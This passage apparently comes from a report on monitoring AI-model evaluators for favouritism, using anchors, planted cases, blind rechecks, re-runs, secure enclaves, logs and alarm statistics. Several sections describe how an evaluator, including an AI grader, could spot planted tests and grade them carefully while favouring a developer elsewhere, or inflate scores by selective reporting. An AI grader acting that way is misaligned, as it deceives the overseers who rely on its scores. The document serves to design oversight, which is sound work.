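Anchors from a third developer would help show which developer the evaluator had begun to treat differently, because a shift toward developer A should change A's gap with both other developers.

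The developers' anchors also have to be about equally good. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 graded the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations more strictly than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 standard deviations more leniently. If A's anchors were strong and B's were weak, switching from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would look like a drift toward A even if neither model's scores depended on who had done the work. The monitor can reduce this risk by matching each of A's anchors with one of B's that has a similar reference score on the same task.

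Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) provides some evidence for checking each source separately. They used answers from one chatbot configuration to learn how to convert an AI grader's scores into reference scores, then tested the conversion on four others. It worked for three but overrated the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful. A check on the first configuration alone would have missed this error. However, the reference scores came from GPT-5, not people, and a deliberately unhelpful chatbot is an extreme case.

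### Leaked, memorised and outdated anchors

Anchors stop working if the evaluator can recognise them. A person who knows which cases are anchors can grade those carefully and the rest generously. A person who has seen the same answer several times may also remember the earlier grade. The monitor should therefore keep the anchors and their reference scores private and mix them into ordinary work, as with planted cases. A developer that obtains the anchors can also train its models to produce similar answers, and the anchors may then no longer show how the evaluator treats that developer's other work.

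An AI grader may have seen the anchors in training. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model could identify 29% of the proposals and the older one 12%. The two versions also disagreed more about proposals that a model recognised, but those proposals tended to be older and better, so recognition may not have been the cause. Asking a model whether it recognises a text isn't enough, because Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals in 36% of cases where it couldn't back this up.

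Sunkavalli checked for memorisation more directly by giving each grader the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely the grader's continuation matched the original. For comparison, Sunkavalli used newly written essays that the graders could not have seen. None of the graders showed signs of memorisation, but Sunkavalli points out that this test can easily miss it.

The monitor can also compare the evaluator's scores on old and new anchors. If an evaluator scores long-used anchors 2 points too high and fresh ones 6 points too high, it may have learned the old ones. The monitor would need many anchors to be sure. With 150 old anchors, 50 new ones and a standard deviation of 15 points in the individual gaps, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a difference of 4 would not be conclusive.

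Anchors also become outdated as models improve. If all the anchors come from models that are two years old, they show how the evaluator grades work that is mediocre by current standards. With the Gemma graders, weak anchors would have made the new version look stricter, when it was more lenient with the best proposals. The monitor has to keep adding anchors from current models, especially near any threshold that matters.

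The standard may also change. Li gives the example of a scoring rule whose meaning changes. For instance, a safety test might at first pass any refusal of a dangerous request, but later require the model to offer safe help too. An evaluator that applies the new rule correctly will disagree with the old reference scores on the anchors, and this disagreement will look like drift. People then have to score the anchors again, and the monitor has to start from a new baseline.

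Replacing anchors can also hide real drift. If the people who set the new reference scores have also become more lenient, the new gaps will be close to zero and the evaluator will appear not to have changed. The monitor should grade the old and new sets side by side for a while, and have outsiders who don't know the developers' names set the new reference scores. It should also keep some of the original anchors sealed and use them only rarely, so that the evaluator has little chance to learn them.

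## Rechecking evaluators with blind repeats and known answers

Anchor items show how an evaluator grades a fixed set of old work. A monitor can find errors in current work by having someone else repeat part of it, or by mixing in cases whose answers the monitor knows. The best evidence that such checks change evaluators' behaviour comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where an experiment combined random rechecks with other reforms.

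### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

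The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the probability of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would choose.
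- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

$$\Delta_p=\frac{\text{auditor's reading}-\text{recheck reading}}{\text{standard deviation of recheck readings}}$$

and averaged the results. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so this index penalises a consistent lean more than carelessness.

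Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without using them to judge the auditors. Auditors reported that 73% of these plants had soot and dust emissions between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The rechecks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If factories had been cleaning their emissions just enough to comply, the recheck readings would have clustered in that range too.

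The table compares the two systems across all pollutants, using figures calculated from Duflo and colleagues' results. The last row assumes that auditors rarely reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
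| False-pass rate | 65% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but didn't end them.

Duflo and colleagues tested whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors by looking at firms that worked under both systems, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. Differences between firms can't explain that, and neither can higher pay alone, since a firm had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting. Cleaner plants would have made compliant reports more likely.

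Subtracting the recheck reading from the auditor's adjusts for actual pollution, but it leaves far fewer readings and less certain evidence. By this measure, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average. Within the same firms, the reform raised reports by an estimated 0.15 standard deviations relative to the rechecks, but if the reform had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate that large about one time in eight.

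### What the reform package leaves open

The experiment can't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts might do little alone. For instance, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose them, even with rechecks, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings.

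There is some non-experimental evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, while the other group's reports stayed flat. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and had shown them how the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings, so new relationships or feedback could explain part of the jump. There was also tentative evidence that after one of their clients was rechecked, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

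The factories polluted less when audits were more honest. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

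More checking does not always reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo and colleagues to one of their project's funders, describes a separate trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but in preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the threat of punishment was still too remote.

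All of this evidence is about factories, and AI evaluators may respond differently. But a recheck should be easier to interpret in AI assessment. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a recheck, while a saved transcript of a model's run stays the same. If a second grader who doesn't know the first grade gives a different one, the disagreement can't be due to a change in the work.

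### Hidden tests in forensic laboratories

Planted cases measure error directly because their answers are known, whereas a recheck compares one fallible judgement with another. Crime laboratories have used planted cases on a large scale, after a long history of using exercises that were easier to recognise as tests.

Accredited laboratories must give their analysts proficiency tests, which are samples whose answers the analysts don't know. *Blind testing in firearms* explains why these tests may overstate accuracy. Analysts usually know they are being tested because the packaging and paperwork differ from those in real cases, so they may work more carefully than usual. Many of the tests are also too easy.

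In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping test samples into the ordinary work of its toxicology, firearms and drugs sections. It later extended the programme to fingerprints, DNA and other biological evidence, and digital media. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory's quality division first studied how each section receives real evidence. It then made samples with known answers and submitted them in the same way, so that each one tested the whole system and not just the analyst. From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests.

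Planted cases should vary in difficulty, as the toxicology section's blood samples did. Of the 317 samples, 89 contained no alcohol and each of the rest had one of five concentrations, starting at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual American legal limit for drivers. A monitor who planted only obvious failures would not find out how an evaluator handles work near a threshold, where favouritism matters most. The evaluator might also learn that unusually bad work is probably a test.

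*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the Houston programme as a way to calculate the error rates that courts often lack for forensic methods. But the firearms results show that a low error rate can be misleading. Examiners made no outright errors in 51 planted cases, but they called 40% of comparisons inconclusive when the correct answer was a definite match or exclusion. An AI evaluator could likewise avoid errors by sending every hard case to an adjudicator. If it refers 40 of 100 planted failures and wrongly passes 3 of the other 60, its false-pass rate is 3% with the referred cases included and 5% without them. The monitor should report the referrals separately and follow them to the adjudicator's decision.

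### Planted cases among AI transcripts

To plant a case in an AI assessment, the monitor needs a transcript that looks ordinary and has a settled grade. The easiest source is work that a program can check, such as code that looks correct but fails a hidden test. For work that requires judgement, the monitor could use real transcripts that several independent experts graded the same way, or add a fault to a good transcript, such as a wrong temperature in a laboratory procedure. It would then remove identifying details and put the transcript in the evaluator's normal queue.

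Planted cases can reveal bias only if they come from at least two developers' models and are equally hard to judge. On a capability benchmark or a safety test, the monitor plants failures and compares how often the evaluator passes each developer's. On a dangerous-capability test, the monitor should instead plant successful attempts and compare how often the evaluator marks each developer's as failures.

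When graders normally see the developer's name, the monitor can also show one transcript under different names. A random half of the human graders would see it as developer A's work, and the rest as developer B's. An AI grader could grade both versions in separate sessions. Any consistent difference in grades must come from the name, because everything else is identical. This test wouldn't reveal a bias toward the developer's writing style, since both versions have the same style.

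A hidden proficiency test like Houston's would cover the whole assessment pipeline. The monitor could thoroughly test an openly available model, then ask a cooperating developer to submit it to the evaluator as an unreleased one. The evaluator would choose the settings, run the test, settle disputes and write its report as usual, and the monitor would compare the verdict with the known result. In a cheaper version, the monitor would give the evaluator a complete batch of saved transcripts, including some crashes and some cheating, and check the evaluator's score. Either version yields only one overall result per attempt, so it's better suited to finding a badly flawed process than to measuring a small bias.

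Evaluators should agree in advance to receive planted cases, without knowing which cases are planted. Houston's analysts and Gujarat's auditors both knew that hidden checks took place. Announcing the practice avoids an unpleasant surprise later and may also deter bias.

### How many cases a monitor needs

Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes 15% of developer A's failures and 5% of developer B's. With $F_A$ and $F_B$ for these rates and $\bar F$ for their average, the number of planted failures needed from each developer is about

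$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar F(1-\bar F)}+0.84\sqrt{F_A(1-F_A)+F_B(1-F_B)}\right)^2}{(F_A-F_B)^2}$$

The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the monitor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the evaluator wrongly passes 15% of A's planted failures and 5% of B's, the formula gives a sample of about 140 from each developer, with about 21 wrong passes for A and 7 for B. The sample needed grows as the difference shrinks, from about 50 per developer to distinguish 25% from 5% to about 435 to distinguish 10% from 5%.

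Even if the cases are independent, as the formula assumes, human graders would have to do a lot of work to reach these numbers. If planted failures make up 5% of an evaluator's work, the evaluator has to grade 5,600 transcripts to give the monitor 280 planted failures. An AI grader can do this cheaply, so planted cases are much more practical for AI graders than for people.

Random rechecks usually need even larger samples, because the monitor can't choose how many failures they contain. If 40% of each model's runs should fail, the monitor has to recheck about 350 runs per developer to get 140 true failures. If only 10% should fail, it has to recheck 1,400. The second grader's own mistakes also make the comparison less reliable. But rechecks use the evaluator's real work, so they contain no artificial cases for the evaluator to spot.

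Rechecks can deter bias even when there are too few of them to measure it. If each falsified result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, as in Gujarat, someone who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. If the chance for each result is 2%, that falls to 18%.

### Running the evaluation again

Regrading a transcript can't show whether the evaluator ran the test fairly, or ran it five times and kept the best result. Someone has to run the test again to check that.

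In September 2026, Raza, Radwan and colleagues proposed in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submitted assessments. The sample would include every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. The remaining re-runs would mostly go to results close to a safety cut-off, such as an unsafe-action rate of almost 20%. So that an AI agent's test could be re-run, the submitter would have to record the version of the test environment, the task, the agent's configuration, the text-generation settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. If the new result fell outside the original confidence interval, the framework would flag it, and a governing body would settle any disagreement.

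The proposal is sensible, but re-running 2% of submissions may not be enough. If 20 organisations make 500 submissions between them, 2% is ten re-runs, too few to include each organisation once. The rule for flagging results could also miss overstated scores. On a 300-question test with a score of 50%, the confidence interval extends almost six points either way, mostly because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. The re-run uses the same questions, so that uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison. An organisation could overstate its score by five points without triggering the rule, even if honest repeats typically differed by only one point. The monitor should compare the gap between the original score and the re-run with the normal variation between repeated runs.

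An exact re-run repeats any bias in the set-up. If the first evaluator used a lenient rubric or an AI grader from the developer's model family, the second evaluator will get the same inflated score. Re-runs are therefore best at catching false or selective reporting. To test the set-up as well, the second evaluator could repeat the run once with the original settings and once with its own grader and prompts. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested their framework in practice, and acknowledge that checking only a sample can't eliminate conflicts of interest.

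Developers update and withdraw models, so re-running an evaluation a few months later may test a different model, unless the developer has agreed to keep the original version available.

Tests of agents can also be expensive. A monitor could repeat only a random sample of the tasks, but the result would be less precise. If chance alone changes the outcome of 20% of tasks between honest runs, re-running 100 tasks gives a standard error of about 4.5 points. The original score would have to be about 12.5 points too high for the monitor to have an 80% chance of noticing. This problem may get worse. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that tests of more complex systems introduce more sources of variation.

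A second evaluator may also have less access than the first. For example, some tests score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, which some developers don't share with outsiders. Raza and colleagues would let evaluators score the generated text instead, but warn against pooling the two kinds of result.

Every evaluator who receives secret test questions could leak them, and sending the questions to a model through the developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer. A trusted third party can hold the questions and run the tests itself. NIST, the US standards institute, is launching a programme that tests models submitted by volunteers on hidden data in an isolated environment, starting with three image-analysis tasks. But this kind of testing requires developers to hand over their models, which leading AI companies rarely do.

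### The Double Blind Evals trial

In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a trial in which neither side had to hand over its secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

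Both tests used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. After each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to, Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs only code that both parties have approved, sends the results to the recipients they chose, and shuts down. Either party can hide parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

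OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software that coordinated the trial, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the model's answers either. The table shows what Google and AVERI could each see.

| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Hidden | Visible |
| Model's answers | Hidden | Visible |
| Model's weights (its learned parameters) | Visible | Hidden |
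| Which developer's model AVERI was grading | Visible | Visible |

The last row matters most for detecting bias. In a double-blind drug trial, the doctors who judge the results don't know which treatment a patient received. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves and knew that they came from Google's model, so the blinding in the AI trial could not stop a grader from favouring Google. It could stop Google from training on the questions, which is the purpose that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) emphasise in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

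AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect everything, because Google's model relied on some proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI also had to trust Google to some extent, because outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system that the enclave used, and Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint. The setup added less than 5% to the computing required, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden.

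According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score for the model, so outsiders have no result to recheck. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model usage from Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

Enclaves could still make rechecks easier by letting a second evaluator run the same secret questions on an archived model without either side exposing its material. The evaluator would also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes and prototypes a related system that would let users verify that they are using a model that passed its audit. A third party could also blind the graders by collecting answers from several developers' models, removing the names and shuffling the answers before grading.

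### Recognising the test or the developer

Planted cases lose their value when evaluators recognise them. Analysts in Houston identified between 5% and 6% of the planted samples, though the true figure could be higher if some kept their suspicions to themselves. If an evaluator grades every recognised case correctly and the rest as usual, the false-pass rate that the monitor measures is

$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-r)\,F_{\text{true}}$$

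where *r* is the share of planted failures that the evaluator recognises. At Houston's rate of recognition, a true rate of 15% would appear as about 14%, which hardly matters. But recognition can hide a bias completely if it differs between developers. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes 15% of A's failures and 5% of B's, and recognises two-thirds of A's planted cases but none of B's. The measured rate is then 5% for both.

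The monitor can ask evaluators to report any case they suspect is a test, then compare how often they flag planted cases and real ones. If they flag 12% of planted cases and 10% of real ones, they are mostly guessing, whereas 40% and 2% would mean the planted cases stand out. For an AI grader, the monitor can ask a separate AI model to sort planted transcripts from ordinary ones, and replace the planted cases if that model does much better than chance. Edited transcripts are especially easy to spot when a later step still refers to something the monitor removed. Naturally occurring failures avoid this problem, so they are preferable when the monitor can find enough of them.

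Hiding the developer's identity is harder than hiding that a transcript is a test. A program can remove company names and standard phrases from a transcript, but the model's style can still reveal the developer, as it did in the *Preference Leakage* experiments. Rewriting the answers only partly solves this.

A monitor can measure how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the developer after they have submitted their grades. With four equally common developers, graders guessing at random would be right about 25% of the time. If they get 80 of 200 guesses right, they can clearly recognise some of the work, though that doesn't prove they favoured any developer.

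Comparing the grades of answers whose developer a grader guessed correctly with the grades of those they guessed wrong can make a fair grader look biased. A grader who thinks developer A makes the best models will tend to guess A whenever an answer is good, so the A answers they identify correctly will have higher grades than A's other answers, even if they graded fairly. To avoid this, the monitor can have separate people guess the developers without seeing any grades. It can then check whether graders favour the A answers that those people identify easily over A answers of the same known quality that they don't.

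## Turning signals into a monitoring system

Some results from anchors, planted cases and comparisons between evaluators will look suspicious by chance. A monitor watching dozens of evaluators therefore has to decide, before any data arrive, what evaluators record, which results count as an alarm, who may see the results, and what happens after an alarm. Apparently nobody has yet tested a complete system of this kind on AI evaluators. The best guide to how one might perform comes from clinical trials, whose organisers have long checked hospitals' data in a similar way.

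### What evaluators have to record

A monitor can calculate a signal only from events that someone recorded at the time.

| Entry in the log | What the monitor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Every run, including crashed, repeated and discarded ones | Counting repeats and exclusions |
| The first grade, saved before anyone reviews it | Comparing scores before and after adjudication |
| Each later change, with its time, author and reason | Checking whether changes tend to favour one developer |
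| The exact version and prompt of any AI grader | Telling a change of grader from an improvement in the models |
| Each human grader's identity, under a code | Finding out which person or team a pattern follows |
| Ties to each developer, such as payments, free usage, shares and past jobs | Testing whether leniency grows with the business at stake |
| The result the developer would prefer | Deciding which direction counts as favourable |

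Evaluators should be able to add entries to the log but not alter old ones. An easy safeguard is to send the monitor a digital fingerprint of the log every day, because the fingerprint will no longer match if anyone edits an old entry.

Records of individual runs are much more useful than summaries. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44% of them. A test for improbable patterns in trials' summary statistics flagged only about 1.6% of 5,087 trials. The two groups of trials and the standards of proof differed, which could explain some of the gap, but the editors also had much more detailed data to examine.

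AI evaluators are now being asked to keep some of these records. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which covers tests that a program or an AI model grades automatically. Under this guidance, evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring rules during testing should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also check AI graders for bias and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

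The network's document calls for the same rubric and grader for every model, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do. That is reasonable, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But it lets an evaluator try harder with one developer's model than with another's, so the log should show how many prompts the evaluator tried for each. The document doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, where evaluators have some of the most room for judgement.

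*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) pays more attention to ties to developers. An audit card briefly describes the context of an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer or others chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also states the evaluators' assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limitations of the work.

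Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully they gave this information. A score of 2 meant a full account and 0 meant none. The reports averaged 1.25 on what had been tested, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports included anything about selection and pay, and none gave a full account. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for the item on outside review by disclosing that there had been none.

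A third effort, Evals-Consensus, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the project as a preregistered consultation of people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. In June the project published its first guidance, recommending shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Individuals and organisations in several sectors signed a statement of support.

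A consensus process tends to keep the recommendations that everyone can accept, and these may not include rules about money and access. Reuel and colleagues, whose review of existing practices fed into the Delphi study, also warn that they may under-represent newer or marginal views because they relied on highly cited work.

Researchers don't agree on which information matters most. Staufer and colleagues examined 25 earlier papers on evaluation and found that 23 made reporting assumptions a central argument, while 14 did not mention how evaluators are selected and paid. Practice also differs between companies and outside researchers. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people in industry said they relied heavily on internal safety tests, which companies often update using records of real users' conversations but rarely describe publicly. The study calls on companies to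 publish at least a general account of their methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, accepts that developers, government agencies and independent researchers will disclose different amounts because their positions and interests differ.

A monitor doesn't need all of this information to be public. A developer or evaluator could give the full log to the monitor in confidence and publish only the audit card.

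### Choosing signals, cases and viewers in advance

A monitor that chooses its signals after looking at the scores can find something suspicious about any evaluator. Before the first check, it should therefore write down each signal's formula, the direction that favours the developer, the amount of data required and the alarm level. Evaluators can also commit to a plan in advance. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) offers a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan before most of the work begins. A monitor that has the evaluator's plan can tell whether a repeated test was planned.

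A program should choose the cases for rechecking at random, after the first grades are final, so that nobody can take extra care with them. It can take a larger share of the cases that matter most, as long as the analysis corrects for this. For example, an evaluator might grade 1,000 runs, of which 100 are borderline. The monitor rechecks 20 of the borderline runs and finds 5 errors, then rechecks 45 of the other 900 and finds 2. Each rechecked borderline run represents 5 runs and each of the others represents 20, so the estimated total is 5 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 65 errors in 1,000 runs, or 6.5%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 7 errors in 65 runs, or 11%.

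The monitor's staff should see only what their jobs require. An analyst can calculate every signal with the developers labelled A, B and C, while someone else holds the key. The people who decide how to respond to an alarm need the real names, because they have to consider the evaluator's ties to the developers. Evaluators should not see one another's grades until they have submitted their own, and developers should never learn which transcripts are planted cases.

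### The alarm budget

Checking five signals for each of 40 evaluators every month means running 40 × 5 × 12 = 2,400 tests a year. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 24 false alarms a year on average, even if every evaluator is fair. Signals calculated from the same grades tend to go off together, so the alarms may come in clusters, but the expected number stays the same. If someone regrades 100 transcripts after each alarm, at 20 minutes per transcript, the false alarms alone will take about 800 hours a year, or nearly half of one person's working year.

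The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%, each test would have to use a significance level of 0.05/2,400, or about one in 48,000. But this makes real bias much harder to detect. If an evaluator's bias amounts to three standard errors in a month's data, a test at the 1% level will detect it in 75% of months, and the corrected test in only 14%.

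Checking less often recovers most of the lost power. With quarterly checks there are 800 tests a year, and each has three times as much data, so the same bias amounts to about 5.2 standard errors. Even with a Bonferroni correction, the monitor would detect it in about 91% of quarters. However, quarterly checks can delay detection by up to three months and may dilute a bias that lasts only a few weeks. To keep checking every month, a monitor could use the betting process that Li developed for AI graders, which needs no correction for repeated looks. With 200 combinations of evaluator and signal, each bet would have to reach 4,000 to keep the total risk at 5%.

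Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of having any. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. Each month the monitor sorts its 200 p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the chance that a fair evaluator would produce a result at least as extreme. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 10%, the monitor finds the largest *k* for which

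$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{200}\times 0.10$$

and raises an alarm for the *k* smallest. If the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0021, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020. The first three pass and the fourth narrowly fails, so if no later p-value meets its own limit, there are three alarms. A Bonferroni correction with the same 10% risk would have used 0.0005 throughout and raised only two. The method allows more false alarms when there is more real bias to find, which suits a first screening. Its usual guarantee requires that the tests be independent or tend to err in the same direction.

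Pooling information across evaluators helps to avoid overreacting to those with little data. If evaluator *e* has an estimated lean $\hat B_e$ with standard error $s_e$, the monitor can pull the estimate toward the average of all evaluators, $\bar B$:

$$B_e^{*}=\bar B+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_e^2}\,(\hat B_e-\bar B)$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the evaluators' true leans. If the average is zero and τ is 3 points, an apparent lean of 8 points shrinks to about 2 points when its standard error is 5, but only to about 5.5 when its standard error is 2. The formula assumes that leans follow a bell curve, so it will shrink the worst cases too much if most evaluators are fair and a few are heavily biased. A mixture model, which lets evaluators fall into distinct groups, may fit better. *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* applies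 one to hospitals.

A monitor has to choose how many false alarms to accept, based on what a recheck costs and how much harm a missed bias would do. If a recheck costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when the evaluator is biased, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of bias exceeds *C/L*. Suppose a recheck costs $4,000. If a missed bias on an ordinary leaderboard costs $40,000, the monitor should recheck when the probability of bias is above 10%. If a missed bias on a dangerous-capability test costs $4 million, the threshold is 0.1%.

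Suppose that one of the 40 evaluators is biased, and that the bias shows up in one signal at three standard errors each month. At the 1% level, a year would bring about 9 true alarms and 24 false ones, so about 27% of alarms would be real. That is enough to justify a recheck in both examples. On the dangerous-capability test, the starting probability of one in 40 is already far above 0.1%, so it would make sense to regrade every important result without waiting for an alarm.

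Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than single ones. The 9 true alarms all concern the same evaluator and signal, while the false ones are scattered. If the months are independent and all the evaluators are fair, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the 200 combinations will produce three or more alarms in a year.

### How clinical trials watch their hospitals

A large drug trial may run at dozens of hospitals, and a single hospital that misreads the instructions or invents data can distort the result. Sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, have traditionally sent staff to each hospital to compare its reports with patients' medical notes. Central statistical monitoring instead compares each hospital's data with the others' and can show where a visit is needed. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) lists typical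 checks for too many round numbers, visits dated on weekends, values too close to the average, and odd correlations.

*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearest test on a known fraud. The researchers reanalysed a stroke-prevention trial that enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One centre enrolled 438 patients, most of whom never received the trial's drugs. The analysts did not know which centre it was or what it had done. Several of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which sells this kind of monitoring software.

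Their software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre, or about 50,000 in all. To account for the multiple tests, it combined each centre's p-values into a weighted geometric mean, giving less weight to tests that largely repeated one another. It then used resampling to calculate one overall p-value for each centre. Five centres had overall p-values below 0.05, and the fraudulent one ranked second, at 0.00007. That centre had reported serious side effects but no minor ones, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little. An evaluator of AI systems who invents or smooths scores could produce similar patterns.

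The centre that ranked first had done nothing wrong, but its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere. The other three had p-values between 0.028 and 0.035, which is unremarkable because chance alone would put about three of 60 centres below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for 60 centres would have left only the first-ranked centre and the fraudulent one, which ranked second.

De Viron and colleagues also tested how early the method could have detected the fraud. Using data up to May 1991, about a quarter of the centre's final total, the centre's p-value was already 0.018. The trial's own team did not begin a detailed statistical assessment until June 1992. But in May 1991 the centre ranked only fourth, and its p-value would not have been significant after correction for 60 centres. It would still have narrowly missed significance in February 1992, but would have been clearly significant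 by December. The method might therefore have given more than a year's warning to a team willing to investigate several innocent centres, but little or none to a team that required strong evidence. The researchers also used clean data, which monitors don't have during a trial.

Other tests of such methods have had mixed results. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports, of which only 11 had even partial information, beyond selected case studies, on which sites really had problems. Methods by Knepper and colleagues found six of seven sites with simulated fraud in the best case, but at most 3 of 11 flags were correct in any scenario.

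Some methods count how many preset limits, or triggers, a site has breached, such as a maximum number of late forms. They don't use statistical tests. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues compared sites that had breached many limits with similar sites that had breached few. According to *Monitoring metrics over time*, the study covered three cancer trials between 2013 and 2016, and each trial set its own limits. The table gives figures that Cragg and colleagues found or calculated for this study's main analysis and for methods by Desmet and colleagues, Knott and colleagues, and O'Kelly.

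| Test | Problem | Problem sites flagged | Sound sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desmet and colleagues | Unusual data | 10 of 12 | 2 of 206 |
| Knott and colleagues | Any problem found on a visit | 11 of 13 | 1 of 8 |
| O'Kelly | Simulated fraud | 1 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| Stenning and colleagues | Serious problem found on a visit | 37 of 71 | 5 of 13 |

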